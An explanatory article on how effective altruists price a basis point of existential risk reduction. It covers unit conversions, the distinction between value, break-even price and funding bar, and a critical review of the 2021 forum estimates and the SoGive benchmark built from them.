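# Willingness to pay per basis point of existential risk reduction

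## What a basis point of existential risk is, and what it means to put a price on it

An existential risk is a chance that some event will end humanity or permanently destroy most of what it could become. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. People who work on these risks often measure progress in basis points, a unit from finance. One basis point (bp) is 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. If a project lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from 3% to 2.99%, it has reduced the risk by one basis point.

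With about eight billion people alive, a one-basis-point (1 in 10,000) chance of everybody dying amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, not counting the people who would have been born later. A donor who wants to reduce existential risk has to decide the most they would pay to reduce it by one basis point. Published answers range from about a million dollars to hundreds of billions, and sometimes more. Much of this spread arises because people use the same unit to answer different questions.

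Most people who have tried to set this price belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses cost-effectiveness estimates to decide where money and careers do the most good. In November 2021, Linch Zhang, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum how many dollars they would trade off against a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who replied to him, later reviewed the answers in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, written for SoGive, a group that analyses charities for donors. SoGive had in practice compared charities with the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, so that donors could weigh, in SoGive's own example, one holiday for a veteran against two lives saved (SoGive, 2021). It wanted a similar benchmark for existential risk.

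The largest funder in the discussion is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, working closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Long-Term Future Fund is much smaller and wholly longtermist, meaning that it gives chiefly to improve the long-term future. Sempere says its managers spent around an hour on each grant. EA Funds, which runs the fund, is now closing it and launching a Transformative AI Fund, and the managers intend to distribute the remaining money in late 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

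### Existential catastrophe and extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into this debate in 2002. He defined it as covering any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential (the forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* reproduces this definition and later ones). Extinction is therefore only one kind of existential catastrophe. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) lists two others, a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia.

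Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, uses premature human extinction as a benchmark and counts any event that is about as bad, or worse, as an existential catastrophe. The benchmark has to be *premature* extinction because humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe. Greaves does not equate existential catastrophe with extinction, although extinction is easy to recognise, because replacement by another intelligent and sentient species need not be a disaster. Extinction also leaves out cases that look similarly bad, such as a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to rule the whole world permanently.

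Those who calculate prices mostly consider only extinction anyway. Sempere does so for simplicity, and the philosopher David Thorstad does so because he thinks whatever value remains after other existential catastrophes may be comparatively small. A permanent dictatorship might kill hardly anyone now living, so a method that counts present lives would put almost no price on preventing it, although on Ord's definition it could be nearly as bad as extinction. Any price derived from the number of people alive today is therefore a price for extinction risk, and applying it to other catastrophes requires a further judgement about how bad those are.

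### Absolute and relative reductions

A basis point is always an absolute change. If the risk is *r*, an absolute reduction of *f* leaves *r* − *f*, while a relative reduction leaves (1 − *f*) × *r*. Thorstad (2023) draws this distinction in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* because people who speak of a "20% reduction" usually mean a relative reduction, but calculations of the value of the future need an absolute one.

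If existential risk is 3%, an absolute reduction of 0.01 percentage points lowers it to 2.99%. A relative reduction of 0.01% lowers it only to 2.9997%, a cut of 0.03 basis points, which is about 33 times smaller. Relative reductions can also mislead because their size in basis points depends on the starting risk. Cutting a 3% risk by 1% removes three basis points, but cutting a one-in-a-million risk this century by 1% removes only 0.0001 basis points. Eliminating that smaller risk entirely would remove a hundredth of a basis point.

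When there are several independent dangers, eliminating one reduces total risk by slightly less than that danger's own probability. Suppose a project eliminates a danger of one basis point while everything else carries a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe. Total risk falls by only 0.83 bp, because in a sixth of cases humanity is lost anyway. Most published prices ignore this difference, but they are too imprecise for it to matter much.

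### Over what period?

The time period matters much more. Figures usually refer to a one-off reduction in risk over the next century, and this can be assumed unless otherwise stated. But some refer to a reduction that recurs every year. Lowering annual risk by 1 bp, from 0.02% to 0.01%, for a hundred years removes about 98 bp of risk over the century.

Sempere answered Zhang's question for both a one-off reduction in risk and a yearly one. *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism*, written by Spencer Ericson for SoGive, lists Sempere's lower bounds as $99 billion for the one-off reduction and $16 trillion for the yearly one. The second number is about 160 times the first, and repeating the reduction a hundred times would by itself account for a factor of nearly 100.

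Other figures concern cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any point in humanity's future. If the risk in each century is *r* and the future could last *N* centuries, cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. Thorstad uses this formula to challenge a well-known claim by Bostrom, who supposed that the Earth could support 10^16 future lives over the next billion years and concluded that cutting existential risk by one chance in 100 million was worth 100 million lives. The multiplication is right, but an absolute cut of that size in *cumulative* risk requires at least a one in 100 million chance of surviving all ten million centuries. For that, the risk per century must fall below about two in a million, whereas many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%.

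Ericson did the same calculation for one basis point and a much shorter future of 800,000 years. Humanity would have to cut its risk per century from one in six to about 11 in 10,000, a reduction of 1,656 bp, and keep it that low in every century.

How much a one-off reduction in risk now lowers cumulative risk depends on the risk in later centuries. Removing one basis point this century lowers cumulative risk by one basis point multiplied by the chance of surviving all later risks. If each of the next ten centuries also carries a one-in-six risk, that chance is (5/6)^10, or about 0.16, so the project lowers risk over the eleven centuries by 0.16 bp. If humanity is instead in what longtermists call a time of perils, with high risk now and permanently low risk soon after, cumulative risk falls by nearly the full basis point. Thorstad's objection therefore greatly affects what a basis point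 this century is worth to someone who cares about the distant future, but not what it costs, because a project's effect on this century's risk doesn't depend on what happens later.

### Converting between units

Authors quote the same rate in three forms: dollars per basis point, basis points per billion dollars, and dollars per "world saved", which means 10,000 basis points. A billion dollars divided by the price of one basis point gives the second form, and that price multiplied by 10,000 gives the third.

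| Dollars per bp | Bp per $1 billion | Dollars per world saved |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| $10 million | 100 | $100 billion |
| $100 million | 10 | $1 trillion |
| $1 billion | 1 | $10 trillion |
| $20 billion | 0.05 | $200 trillion |

The bottom row comes from an interview in which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioned $200 trillion per world saved, which Sempere restates as $20 billion per basis point. The larger figure is the same rate scaled up to 10,000 bp. Nobody could buy that much risk reduction at that rate, because a total risk of one in six contains only 1,667 bp, and the last of them would surely cost far more than the first.

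As Sempere notes beside his own results, the average of a set of prices does not convert into the average of the corresponding yields. Suppose a project is equally likely to cost $10 million or $1 billion per basis point. Its average price is $505 million per basis point. Its yield is either 100 bp or 1 bp per billion dollars, and the average of 50.5 bp per billion corresponds to a price of about $20 million per basis point. For a funder with a fixed sum to spend, the average yield is the one to use, because it gives the expected number of basis points the money will buy.

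### Three things a price can mean

Even with the unit fixed, the question "what would you pay for a basis point?" is ambiguous. Sempere distinguishes three questions that people answer when they name a figure.

The price of a basis point may mean its *value*, which is the worth of the lives at stake. This is calculated as the number of people who would live, times the dollar value of a life, times 0.0001. Sempere suggests $50,000 to $100,000 or more for a year of life, reasoning that people cherish their lives and would pay a lot for another year if they had no cheaper way to get one. If we count only the eight billion people now alive and value forty more years for each at $100,000 a year, a basis point is worth $3.2 trillion.

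The question may instead be how reducing existential risk compares with the best alternative way of helping people. The formula then replaces the value of a life with the lowest price at which a donor can save one, around $5,000 through the best global health charities. The same 800,000 expected lives now come to $4 billion. This is the *break-even price*, at which reducing risk does as much good per dollar as malaria nets. It is 800 times lower than the value solely because the formula uses a different dollar figure per life.

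How much a funder with a limited budget should pay is a separate question. To answer it, Sempere starts from the available projects and asks how much the next dollar can reduce risk. This gives the *funding bar*, the highest cost per basis point that the funder should accept given its budget and other options. A tighter bar means a lower maximum cost.

Sempere uses headphones to explain the difference between what something is worth and what one should pay for it. He once estimated that good headphones were worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him, through better mental health and more productive work. If there were no other way to get them, he would pay $6,000. But shops sell excellent headphones for less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be foolish even though they are worth that much to him. He suspects that people have often made this mistake with existential risk, and that it has inflated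 valuations of longtermist projects.

Coefficient Giving publishes both the value it places on a year of healthy life and the most it will usually pay for one through its global health grants. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* values a healthy year at about 100,000 units, each equal to the benefit of one more dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. Yet its bar for grants is roughly $50 per healthy year. It would usually turn down a grant that bought healthy years at $60 each because it expects to find better uses for the money, not because it thinks a year of life is worth less than $60.

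The gap exists because a fixed budget runs out. A fund with $10 billion that valued a basis point at $3.2 trillion could not afford one at even a hundredth of that, and at $4 billion apiece it would be finished after two and a half. It does best to buy the cheapest reductions first and work upwards, and its bar is the cost of the dearest one it can still afford, which more money would loosen. (Sempere adds that money is not always the scarce thing. If a field lacks people who can run good projects, a funder may have cash left over after it has paid for everything worthwhile.)

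Each figure suits a different decision-maker. The value suits a body that weighs existential risk against all other social spending. Thorstad observes that many governments already price a life-year at tens of thousands of dollars when they assess policies. Sempere assigns the break-even price to donors choosing between global health and existential risk, and the funding bar to donors who have settled on existential risk and must pick a project. A project that removes one basis point for $2 billion costs far less than the value, and it is twice as cost-effective as malaria nets even if future people count for nothing. But a funder that can still find basis points at $100 million each should reject it, because the same $2 billion would buy twenty.

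## Asking people for a figure

The simplest way to find a funding bar is to ask people who know the field where they would set it. Zhang's forum question of November 2021 is the best-known attempt, and most later lists of prices draw on its answers. Zhang wanted a price per basis point to help research organisations rule out some of the dangers they might study. Ord puts the risk from asteroids at about one in a million this century, which is 0.01 bp. At $100 million per basis point, even a project that removed all of that risk would justify only $1 million. Climate change, at about one in 1,000, would justify up to $1 billion. Zhang reasoned that if every realistic project against one of these dangers costs far more than the amount justified, researchers shouldn't prioritise that danger for the sake of the long-term future, although they might have other reasons to study it.

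### The question

Zhang asked how many "EA 2021 $s" his readers would trade for a basis point of risk reduction. He meant money held by donors in the effective altruism movement, at 2021 prices, though he also allowed an equivalent in skilled people's time. He told readers to assume that the money came from a funder, such as Open Philanthropy, that closely shared the movement's aims and was not too short of ready cash. The question is therefore about a funding bar, because anyone deciding how much to pay from a shared pool of money has to consider what else the money could buy. Zhang confirmed to one reader that he was asking about marginal spending, not what past spending had achieved.

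Zhang defined existential risk as any outcome that would permanently hold the value of Earth-originating intelligent life below 50% of what it could otherwise have been. Extinction leaves 0% of that value, and a future as bad as the best one is good leaves −100%. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions contain no such number, so Zhang's is more precise, but it also puts very unequal losses in the same class. A catastrophe that leaves 45% of the value counts as much as extinction, although preventing it saves only 55% as much, and one that permanently leaves 55% doesn't count at all. Someone thinking of extinction and someone thinking of a lasting but mediocre future would therefore be pricing different things. None of the people whose answers are discussed below adjusted for this.

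The question also set no time period. Simon Skade, one of the respondents, pointed out that with this definition it seemed to cover humanity's whole future, and suggested limiting it to the next century or two. Zhang decided against another edit, because people had many different objections to the wording and he doubted a new wording would change their answers much. He was probably right about most of them, since they seem to have had this century in mind anyway. But the two readings can differ a great deal if later centuries are dangerous too.

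### Zhang's own answer

Zhang answered his own question with a different recommendation at each of several prices. At about $100 million per basis point, he was comfortable saying the movement should fund a project, provided the estimate behind it was "resilient", meaning further research would be unlikely to change it much. At about $300 million, he leaned towards funding if the opportunity was urgent, but otherwise wanted more estimates and research first.

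At about $1 billion he leaned weakly against paying for the project itself but still thought that research and seed funding were worthwhile. Research might show that the project was better than it looked, and the movement might later have more money and so a looser bar. He thought this applied especially to projects with simple arguments behind them, since governments or billionaires outside the movement might eventually pay for those. Far above $10 billion he was against funding and leaned weakly against deep research too. He made an exception for plans of extraordinary scale or clarity. A guaranteed plan to solve the risk from AI for $100 trillion would be worth working out, he wrote, though the movement could not pay for it. (If AI carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, that plan would cost $100 billion per basis point.)

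People usually shorten this answer to a range. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* lists it as roughly $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, and Zhang later referred to his "100M-1B estimates". The range is misleading as a statement of willingness to pay, because he leaned against funding at $1 billion. The most he would pay for an ordinary project lay somewhere between $100 million and $1 billion, and at $300 million he favoured funding only an urgent one.

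A reader asked Zhang whether the same rate held for tiny projects, such as paying $100,000 to reduce risk by 0.00001%, a thousandth of a basis point. Zhang said yes, but he didn't know how anyone could get a robust estimate of so small an effect. At that size, the time the movement's staff spend finding, checking and running a project also becomes a large part of its cost. The best example he could think of was a $100,000 asteroid project that averted a tenth of the one-in-a-million risk, which would exactly meet his price. He would consider it a good deal if outsiders could run it with little supervision and it had no serious downside.

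He reached the $100 million figure by working back from a single project. He knew of at least one proposal that people had thought not worth funding a few years earlier but now thought worth funding, although as far as he knew nobody had learned anything important about it since. He inferred that funding standards had loosened. He then divided the project's cost by the risk he thought it would remove, which gave a price that funders were evidently now willing to pay.

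Zhang then made two adjustments, both of which raised the price. First, he might have liked the project more than funders did and so overestimated how much risk it would remove. Suppose, with invented numbers because Zhang published none for the project, that it cost $20 million and he believed it would remove 0.2 bp, a price of $100 million per basis point. If funders believed it would remove only a third as much, they had in effect agreed to pay $300 million per basis point. Second, he expected more capital to reach longtermist causes than the current bar seemed to imply, and a richer funder can afford to pay more per basis point.

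The method is reasonable, but it gives only a minimum for the funders' bar. A project they accept must cost no more than the bar, and they might have been willing to pay more. That fits the confident "yes" at $100 million and the hesitation above it. The method also assumes that funders changed their minds because of cost-effectiveness, when they might have found a better team to run the project. Readers can't check this, because Zhang declined to name the project when one asked.

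Zhang mentioned two other people who had arrived at similar numbers. One was a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund he had talked to informally. The other was a friend who had divided all the movement's available money by the remaining existential risk, then applied a factor for the difference between average and marginal projects. The friend's answer was slightly below Zhang's, but Zhang did not report the factor. Dividing $50 billion, the figure Skade used for the movement's funds, by Ord's total risk of one in six gives $30 million per basis point. The next basis point would have to cost about 3.3 times as much as the average one for the result to reach $100 million.

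### Three other judgements about marginal spending

Oliver Habryka, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, gave a "very rough gut estimate" of $1 billion per basis point, and probably more at the margin. He thought the movement was already funding projects that were definitely more cost-effective than that, but he saw very little hope of expanding them drastically without making them worse. He also thought the movement had plenty of money and was shorter of other things. If the cheaper projects cannot absorb more money, donors with money left over have to pay more per basis point for the next project than for those they already fund.

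Skade made the same reasoning more explicit. He thought a basis point of risk reduction was worth many times the world's annual output, but that nobody should pay close to that much, because the same money could reduce risk further elsewhere. To estimate how much risk the money would otherwise remove, he asked how much more likely a catastrophe in the next 100 years would become if the movement lost a given sum, assuming for simplicity that it had $50 billion. He gave his own estimates for six sums, and the last two columns below follow from them.

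| Money lost | Chance of catastrophe | Extra risk | Average cost per bp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 bp | – |
| $2 billion | 10.13% | 13 bp | $154 million |
| $5 billion | 10.35% | 35 bp | $143 million |
| $10 billion | 10.8% | 80 bp | $125 million |
| $20 billion | 12% | 200 bp | $100 million |
| $50 billion | 17% | 700 bp | $71 million |

Skade's answer comes from the $2 billion row. Losing $2 billion adds 0.13 percentage points of risk, so each basis point costs $2 billion divided by 13, or about $154 million. He concluded that the movement should fund anything cheaper than that, because its least useful $2 billion would do no better. The cost per basis point is lower in the rows for larger losses, because a larger loss cuts into better spending. On his numbers, the whole $50 billion reduces risk at an average cost of $71 million per basis point, less than half the marginal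 price.

For anyone who cares about risk after this century, he multiplied the price by 1/(1 − *z*), where *z* is the chance that humanity survives the next 100 years but later suffers a catastrophe. With *z* at 50%, his $154 million becomes $308 million per basis point of cumulative risk.

Skade's calculation is weak because it depends on a tiny difference between two guesses. Had he written 10.1% instead of 10.13%, the price would have been $200 million, and 10.2% would have made it $100 million. Nobody can tell these probabilities apart by introspection. The larger losses are easier to think about, since many people will have some opinion on whether the movement's entire wealth is worth seven percentage points of risk. But the rows for those losses give average costs, and a funding bar should be based on the marginal cost.

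Zach Stein-Perlman guessed that $50 million would reduce existential risk by a basis point if a funder directed it well across technical AI safety research, AI governance research and movement-building. He doubled the figure to $100 million for longtermist funding in general, because not all of that money is so well spent.

Then he tried a reversal test, which checks a trade by asking whether you would also accept it in the opposite direction. Would he take $100 million away from longtermist organisations in exchange for one basis point? He "absolutely" would not. So he looked for the sum at which he would feel uneasy about the trade either way, and both of his figures halved, to $25 million for well-directed money and $50 million for longtermist funding as a whole. The Long-Term Future Fund had spent less than $6 million in its entire history, he pointed out, and he thought that $100 million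 granted reasonably well would do more than remove "a single measly basis point". (At $25 million per basis point, everything that the fund had spent would have bought about a quarter of one.)

Stein-Perlman attributed the change to how he had first framed the question. He had asked himself what sum he would feel comfortable saying could buy a basis point. A cautious person answers that with a sum that is almost certainly enough, which is more than the basis point is likely to cost, so a funder who uses that sum as its bar will overpay. Stein-Perlman suspected that other respondents had made the same mistake and urged them to check that they would really give up the sum they had named. Skade's method already includes this check because it starts from money lost, and it still produced $154 million.

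Habryka's $1 billion is 40 times Stein-Perlman's lower figure, but they may disagree less about the facts than this suggests. Habryka also believed that the movement was funding some projects that cost less than $1 billion per basis point. They differed mostly in which money they imagined spending. Stein-Perlman pictured organisations giving up funds that they would have used well, whereas Habryka pictured a movement with more money than good uses for it. Zhang told Stein-Perlman that he felt much better about taking dollars from Open Philanthropy's reserves than from existing longtermist organisations. Zhang's question assumed a large funder with cash available, so Habryka's reading fits it better. A small donor who can still find understaffed projects has more reason to use a figure near Stein-Perlman's.

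### SoGive's median

Ericson tried to derive SoGive's benchmark for existential risk from these answers. Ericson started with a list compiled by Vasco Grilo, another forum user, then expanded it and sorted it into three columns.

| Respondent | Highly cost-effective | Middling | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | $100 million | $300 million to $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Cotra | – | $20 billion | – |
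| Habryka | – | $1 billion | – |
| Sempere | $99 billion | $16 trillion to $330 trillion | $3,800 trillion |
| Anonymous | $100 million | $10 billion | – |
| Skade | – | $154 million | – |
| William Kiely | $34 million | $100 million | $340 million |
| Stein-Perlman | $25 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| **Median** | **$100 million** | **$1 billion** | **$5.17 billion** |

The rows are answers to different questions. Cotra did not take part in the thread, and her $20 billion comes from the interview about Open Philanthropy's spending. Kiely worked back from someone else's opinion of the Long-Term Future Fund, a method he himself called the wrong one. The anonymous person privately messaged Grilo a price of $1 trillion to $100 trillion per catastrophe averted. Sempere's row contains values derived from what future lives are worth, and it mixes one-off reductions with reductions repeated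 every year. Ericson left out another value-based answer, of about $3.5 billion.

The medians follow from the table if Zhang's middling range counts as two entries and Sempere's counts as one. They depend heavily on Sempere's row. Without it, the low median falls to $67 million and the central one to $650 million. The upper median falls from $5.17 billion to $340 million, because only Zhang, Kiely and Stein-Perlman are left in that column. With three or four entries spread this widely, a median gives little protection against outliers. Dropping Cotra's figure as well lowers the central median to $300 million.

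Zhang's own entry is also a problem. Ericson lists Zhang's upper bound as $10 billion, but Zhang had said he would refuse to fund even most research at prices far above that, and he already leaned against funding at $1 billion. If the upper column is meant to show the most that respondents would pay, his entry should be $1 billion or less.

Grilo's earlier list gave a different result from much of the same material. He left out Sempere and expressed the answers as basis points per billion dollars. The median of his six entries was 2.17 bp per $1 billion, or about $460 million per basis point. The median of the same six answers in dollars per basis point would have been $650 million. The two differ because the median of an even number of entries is the average of the middle two, and averaging those two before converting the units gives a different result from averaging them afterward. Two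 careful readers of the thread could therefore arrive at central figures that differ by a factor of two.

Ericson converted the dollar medians to pounds at a rate of 0.75 and suggested £750 million per basis point as a tentative "SoGive Longtermist Gold Standard", with a reasonable range of £75 million to £3.88 billion. A reader asked why SoGive would use other people's median rather than stay consistent with its own benchmark for saving lives. Ericson replied that the value-based calculation was only one estimate, and an outlier reached by a completely different method.

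That calculation gave a range from £4 billion, which is 800,000 lives at SoGive's standard of £5,000 each, to £2.5 × 10^55 for the largest future Ericson considered. Several estimates in the table are inside this range, although Ericson wrongly wrote that they all fall below it. At the same exchange rate, the range starts at about $5.3 billion, which is less than Sempere's lowest entry of $99 billion, Cotra's $20 billion, and the $10 billion entries for Zhang and the anonymous respondent. The three medians do fall below the range, as the highest is just under £4 billion.

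The mistake matters because Ericson went on to explain the supposed gap. Ericson suggested that respondents might have imagined a small future or discounted it, but had probably reduced their figures to allow for uncertainty. A reader of the post offered a simpler explanation, that respondents were thinking about what a limited budget could achieve and would pay higher prices if there were more money. The respondents' comments support the reader's explanation, since Habryka and Skade both discussed how good the next project would be and neither mentioned reducing their figures for uncertainty about the size of the future. The entries that do fall inside SoGive's range include Sempere's, which did estimate value.

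Another reader doubted that SoGive needed a threshold, since it could start with the most cost-effective project and work down the list until its money ran out. Ericson answered that with a threshold, a donor can decide to save the money for better opportunities if nothing available this year meets it. That use is sensible, but it requires a threshold that reflects the donor's own budget and prospects. The median doesn't, because the people who gave the figures were thinking of Open Philanthropy's money.

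### How much the answers are worth as evidence

Only Zhang, Habryka, Skade and Stein-Perlman both judged what marginal money could do and gave their reasons in public. They chose to reply to a post on a forum where most readers already took existential risk seriously. Someone who thought philanthropy could hardly affect these risks would have had little reason to name a price. Their answers are therefore some evidence of opinion inside the movement in late 2021, but very little evidence of informed opinion in general.

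Respondents could also see each other's figures. Zhang published his own tiers alongside the question, and Stein-Perlman's answer includes an explicit comparison with them. Only Skade guarded against this, by asking readers to write down their own probabilities before scrolling to his.

Even people who never saw the thread might have arrived at similar prices, because they started from the same inputs. Ord's one in six was the standard estimate of total risk, and people had a rough idea of how many billions the movement held. Anyone who divides the money by the risk, as Zhang's friend did, and allows moderately for diminishing returns will get a price near $100 million. Agreement between people who calculate this way confirms their arithmetic but adds no evidence about what projects can achieve.

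Zhang became uneasy about how people were using his figures, and in September 2022 he added a note to his answer calling them off-the-cuff and "very not robust". He didn't think they were crazy, partly because others had independently come to similar ones, and he accepted that people with little time might roughly defer to them. But he feared that too much later writing, or too many large decisions, would rest on them and cause information cascades, in which each person copies earlier judgements, so the apparent agreement grows while the evidence stays the same. He had also come to think there were more reasons to raise his prices than to lower them, but he thought overspending on marginal projects did more harm than underspending, which was a reason to stay cautious.

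Much of what Zhang feared had happened or was about to. In a separate discussion, one commenter defended a price of under $10 billion for a 0.1% reduction in extinction risk, or under $1 billion per basis point, partly by pointing to Zhang's estimate. The commenter acknowledged that Zhang had thought about it for only a few hours, though he was well informed and others had thought about it for longer. According to *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Thomas Kwa wrote a private list of prices for everything in effective altruism by working back from Zhang's figure. Ericson quoted Zhang's warning in full, then based a proposed standard on a table with four entries from Zhang's answer. In June 2024, Grilo (2024) still used Zhang's median in an example in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*. The example treated this willingness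 to pay as the amount of extinction risk that a dollar actually removes, although it was part of a line of reasoning that Grilo went on to challenge.

SoGive had used a much more careful procedure for its other benchmarks. *Guided moral weights clarification tools* describes how the charity reached its standard moral weights through a Delphi process, in which its analysts first recorded their weights and reasoning anonymously. They then received each other's answers and reasoning, notes from interviews with wealthy donors, and results from two surveys, one of a large sample and one of the effective altruism community. They revised their weights without knowing which colleague had made which argument, and SoGive took the median. One result was that saving a life is worth as much as averting 30 years of depression. SoGive used no comparable process for its longtermist standard, although people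 know far less about the quantity it concerns.

Ericson recognised this, warned that the estimates were not robust enough for the most important decisions, and recommended a survey of funders, charities and experts. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have carried out such a survey, or a Delphi exercise on the price of a basis point. Sempere's review of past thresholds, which he posted on the forum in July 2026 after leaving it unpublished for some years, does not mention one. He recommends expert intuition only "in moderation". He says it could work if the experts have good judgement, but thinks funders have too few estimation tools to stop relying on it soon.

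A Delphi panel would deal with some of the faults of the 2021 thread. Anonymous first answers would reduce copying, and a chosen panel would include people who don't read the forum. The organisers would have to settle in advance whose budget the panel was spending and what period the risk covered. But experts improve their judgement by finding out when they were wrong, and no grantmaker has learned whether a grant removed a basis point. A better survey would therefore measure funders' beliefs more accurately, but those beliefs might be no closer to the truth.

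The large surveys since 2021 have asked about probabilities. In 2022 the organisation that became the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which over 200 forecasters estimated the chances of various catastrophes. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth*, a later analysis, used those forecasts to calculate how much spending they would justify. It concluded that, under a number of assumptions, even fairly low estimates of risk justify fairly high spending, provided that cost-effective projects exist. The forecasters did not name a price, and the proviso doesn't specify how cost-effective a project must be, which a funding bar would have to do.

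In February 2026, 59 attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, answered a survey about risk and priorities. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. They also said which fields should receive more resources, but were not asked what a basis point of risk reduction should cost. In memos written for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talented people rather than money. Habryka said much the same about the whole movement in 2021, and gave it as his reason for naming figures of $1 billion and above.

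## Deriving the value of a basis point from the value of lives

The value of a basis point can also be calculated from the lives it would save in expectation. This requires deciding whose lives count and how much to pay to save each one, but it doesn't require a view about grants or budgets. Depending on those choices, the result ranges from a few billion dollars to more money than exists.

### People alive today

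Khorton, a forum user who answered Zhang's question, gave the simplest version, which compares existential risk reduction with the best charities' cost of saving a life. With seven billion people alive, a one-basis-point reduction saves 700,000 lives in expectation. At $5,000 per life, saving that many through the best charities would cost $3.5 billion (or $4 billion if eight billion people are alive). Khorton concluded that a donor with perfect knowledge should be willing to pay up to that much, even without caring greatly about future people.

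This calculation treats every life as equally long. But malaria nets mostly save young children, and the average person alive has already lived about half of theirs. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, put the mean age of the world's 7.6 billion people at 38 and their life expectancy at 70.5, leaving them an average of 32.5 years. If everyone died tomorrow, 247 billion years of life would be lost, so a basis point protects 24.7 million. Thorstad uses about $100 per life-year as the benchmark for the best global health charities. At that rate, a basis point is worth about $2.5 billion.

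Lewis was writing for people with a "person-affecting" view, who think it good to make people happy but see little or no value in creating more happy people. Many of them assume that existential risk hardly matters on their view. To test this, he assumed that extinction risk is 1% over the century, and that spending $1 billion every year would lower it to 0.99%. Using ranges for his inputs instead of single numbers, he got a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200. That is far more than the best global health charities spend to save a year of life, but less than rich countries spend to do so through extra healthcare.

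Lewis's result is unfavourable mainly because of the cost he assumed. He supposed that spending $1 billion a year for a hundred years would reduce the risk by one basis point. That is $100 billion per basis point, 40 times the $2.5 billion at which risk reduction would match the charities. Lewis called his assumptions conservative, and several commenters thought the risk was higher or easier to reduce. One imagined a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, which an extra $1 billion of safety research could cut to 9.9%. That would save people now alive for $125 each, although the commenter was probably "not quite as optimistic" as this. Under the same ethical assumptions, the cost would be $100 million per basis point, a thousandth of Lewis's figure.

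People with person-affecting views also have to decide whose lives count in a catastrophe that is decades away. If only people alive now count, a basis point is worth less the later the catastrophe comes, because more of them will have died of something else. Lewis mentioned another version, which counts whoever is alive when the catastrophe happens. Carl Shulman replied that almost anything we do now changes who will be conceived later, so that version has to be about the number of people rather than particular people.

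Near-term extinction would also reduce the value of the alternative. A reader of Ericson's post for SoGive pointed out that if humanity has only five years left, a child saved from malaria gains five years rather than about 40. Malaria nets would then be an eighth as good, and the break-even price of a basis point would be eight times as high. An increase that large requires near-certain extinction. With a 10% chance of extinction in five years, the child still gains 36.5 years on average, and the break-even price rises by only about a tenth.

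### The next few generations

In 2023 Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities considered the case where we also care about our grandchildren and perhaps their grandchildren. She counted everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years equally, assumed that population and quality of life stay near today's levels, and gave no value to anyone living after that. She called this the common-sense case for reducing existential risk because it doesn't rely on space settlement or digital minds.

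Duffy then modelled twelve hypothetical projects that cost $100 million each. They differed in how likely they were to have any effect, how likely that effect was to be good, and how much risk they removed if they worked. She found that a project had to remove about 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion in expectation to be ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation. That is about $670 million per basis point.

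This figure is not a break-even price, because it includes a factor of ten. Duffy's estimates were so imprecise that she didn't want to rank two causes that differed by less than that. Her results imply that a basis point is worth roughly 120 million healthy years, or 150 years for each of the 800,000 people it protects. Malaria nets buy about 19 healthy years per $1,000 in her model, so the two do equal good at a little over $6 billion per basis point. This price is higher than Khorton's because Duffy counts future generations.

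She also compared the projects with campaigns to free hens from cages. The break-even price then depends on how much a hen's suffering matters. With moral weights based on Rethink Priorities' research, existential risk reduction does as much good per dollar as the campaigns at about $106 million per basis point, and with much lower weights for hens, at about $1.6 billion. Because the break-even price depends on the alternative, it may be much lower for a donor who already gives to animal charities than for one who gives to malaria nets.

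The $670 million figure also assumes risk neutrality, which means judging a gamble only by its average result. In some of Duffy's scenarios, if a project has any effect, there is a 45% chance that it increases existential risk. A donor who is even slightly averse to having no effect or doing harm would rather do nothing than fund such a project.

### Everyone who might ever live

Sempere extended Khorton's answer to all future generations with a formula:

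value of one basis point = 0.0001 × *N* × *X* / *d*

Here *N* is the population, which stays the same for ever, *X* is the willingness to pay per person, and *d* is the annual discount rate. Each year counts for 1 − *d* times as much as the year before. Added together, all future years are worth 1/*d* times the first, so a discount rate of 5% makes the entire future worth 20 years. Sempere worked through three cases. (He once prints the factor as 0.01, but his results use 0.0001.)

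| Population | Value per person | Discount rate | The future in years (1/*d*) | Value of one bp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | $5,000 | 5% | 20 | $70 billion |
| 10 billion | $10,000 | 3% | 33 | $333 billion |
| 10 billion | $10,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | $100 trillion |

The discount rate can reflect caring less about people the further away they are in time, or caring about them equally but expecting some unavoidable risk of extinction every year. Sempere used 0.01% for what he would do as a central planner for the world, since he hardly discounts people just for living in the future. Switching to that rate multiplied the value by 300, and a commenter complained that the value of an endless future "varies a crazy amount" even between reasonable rates.

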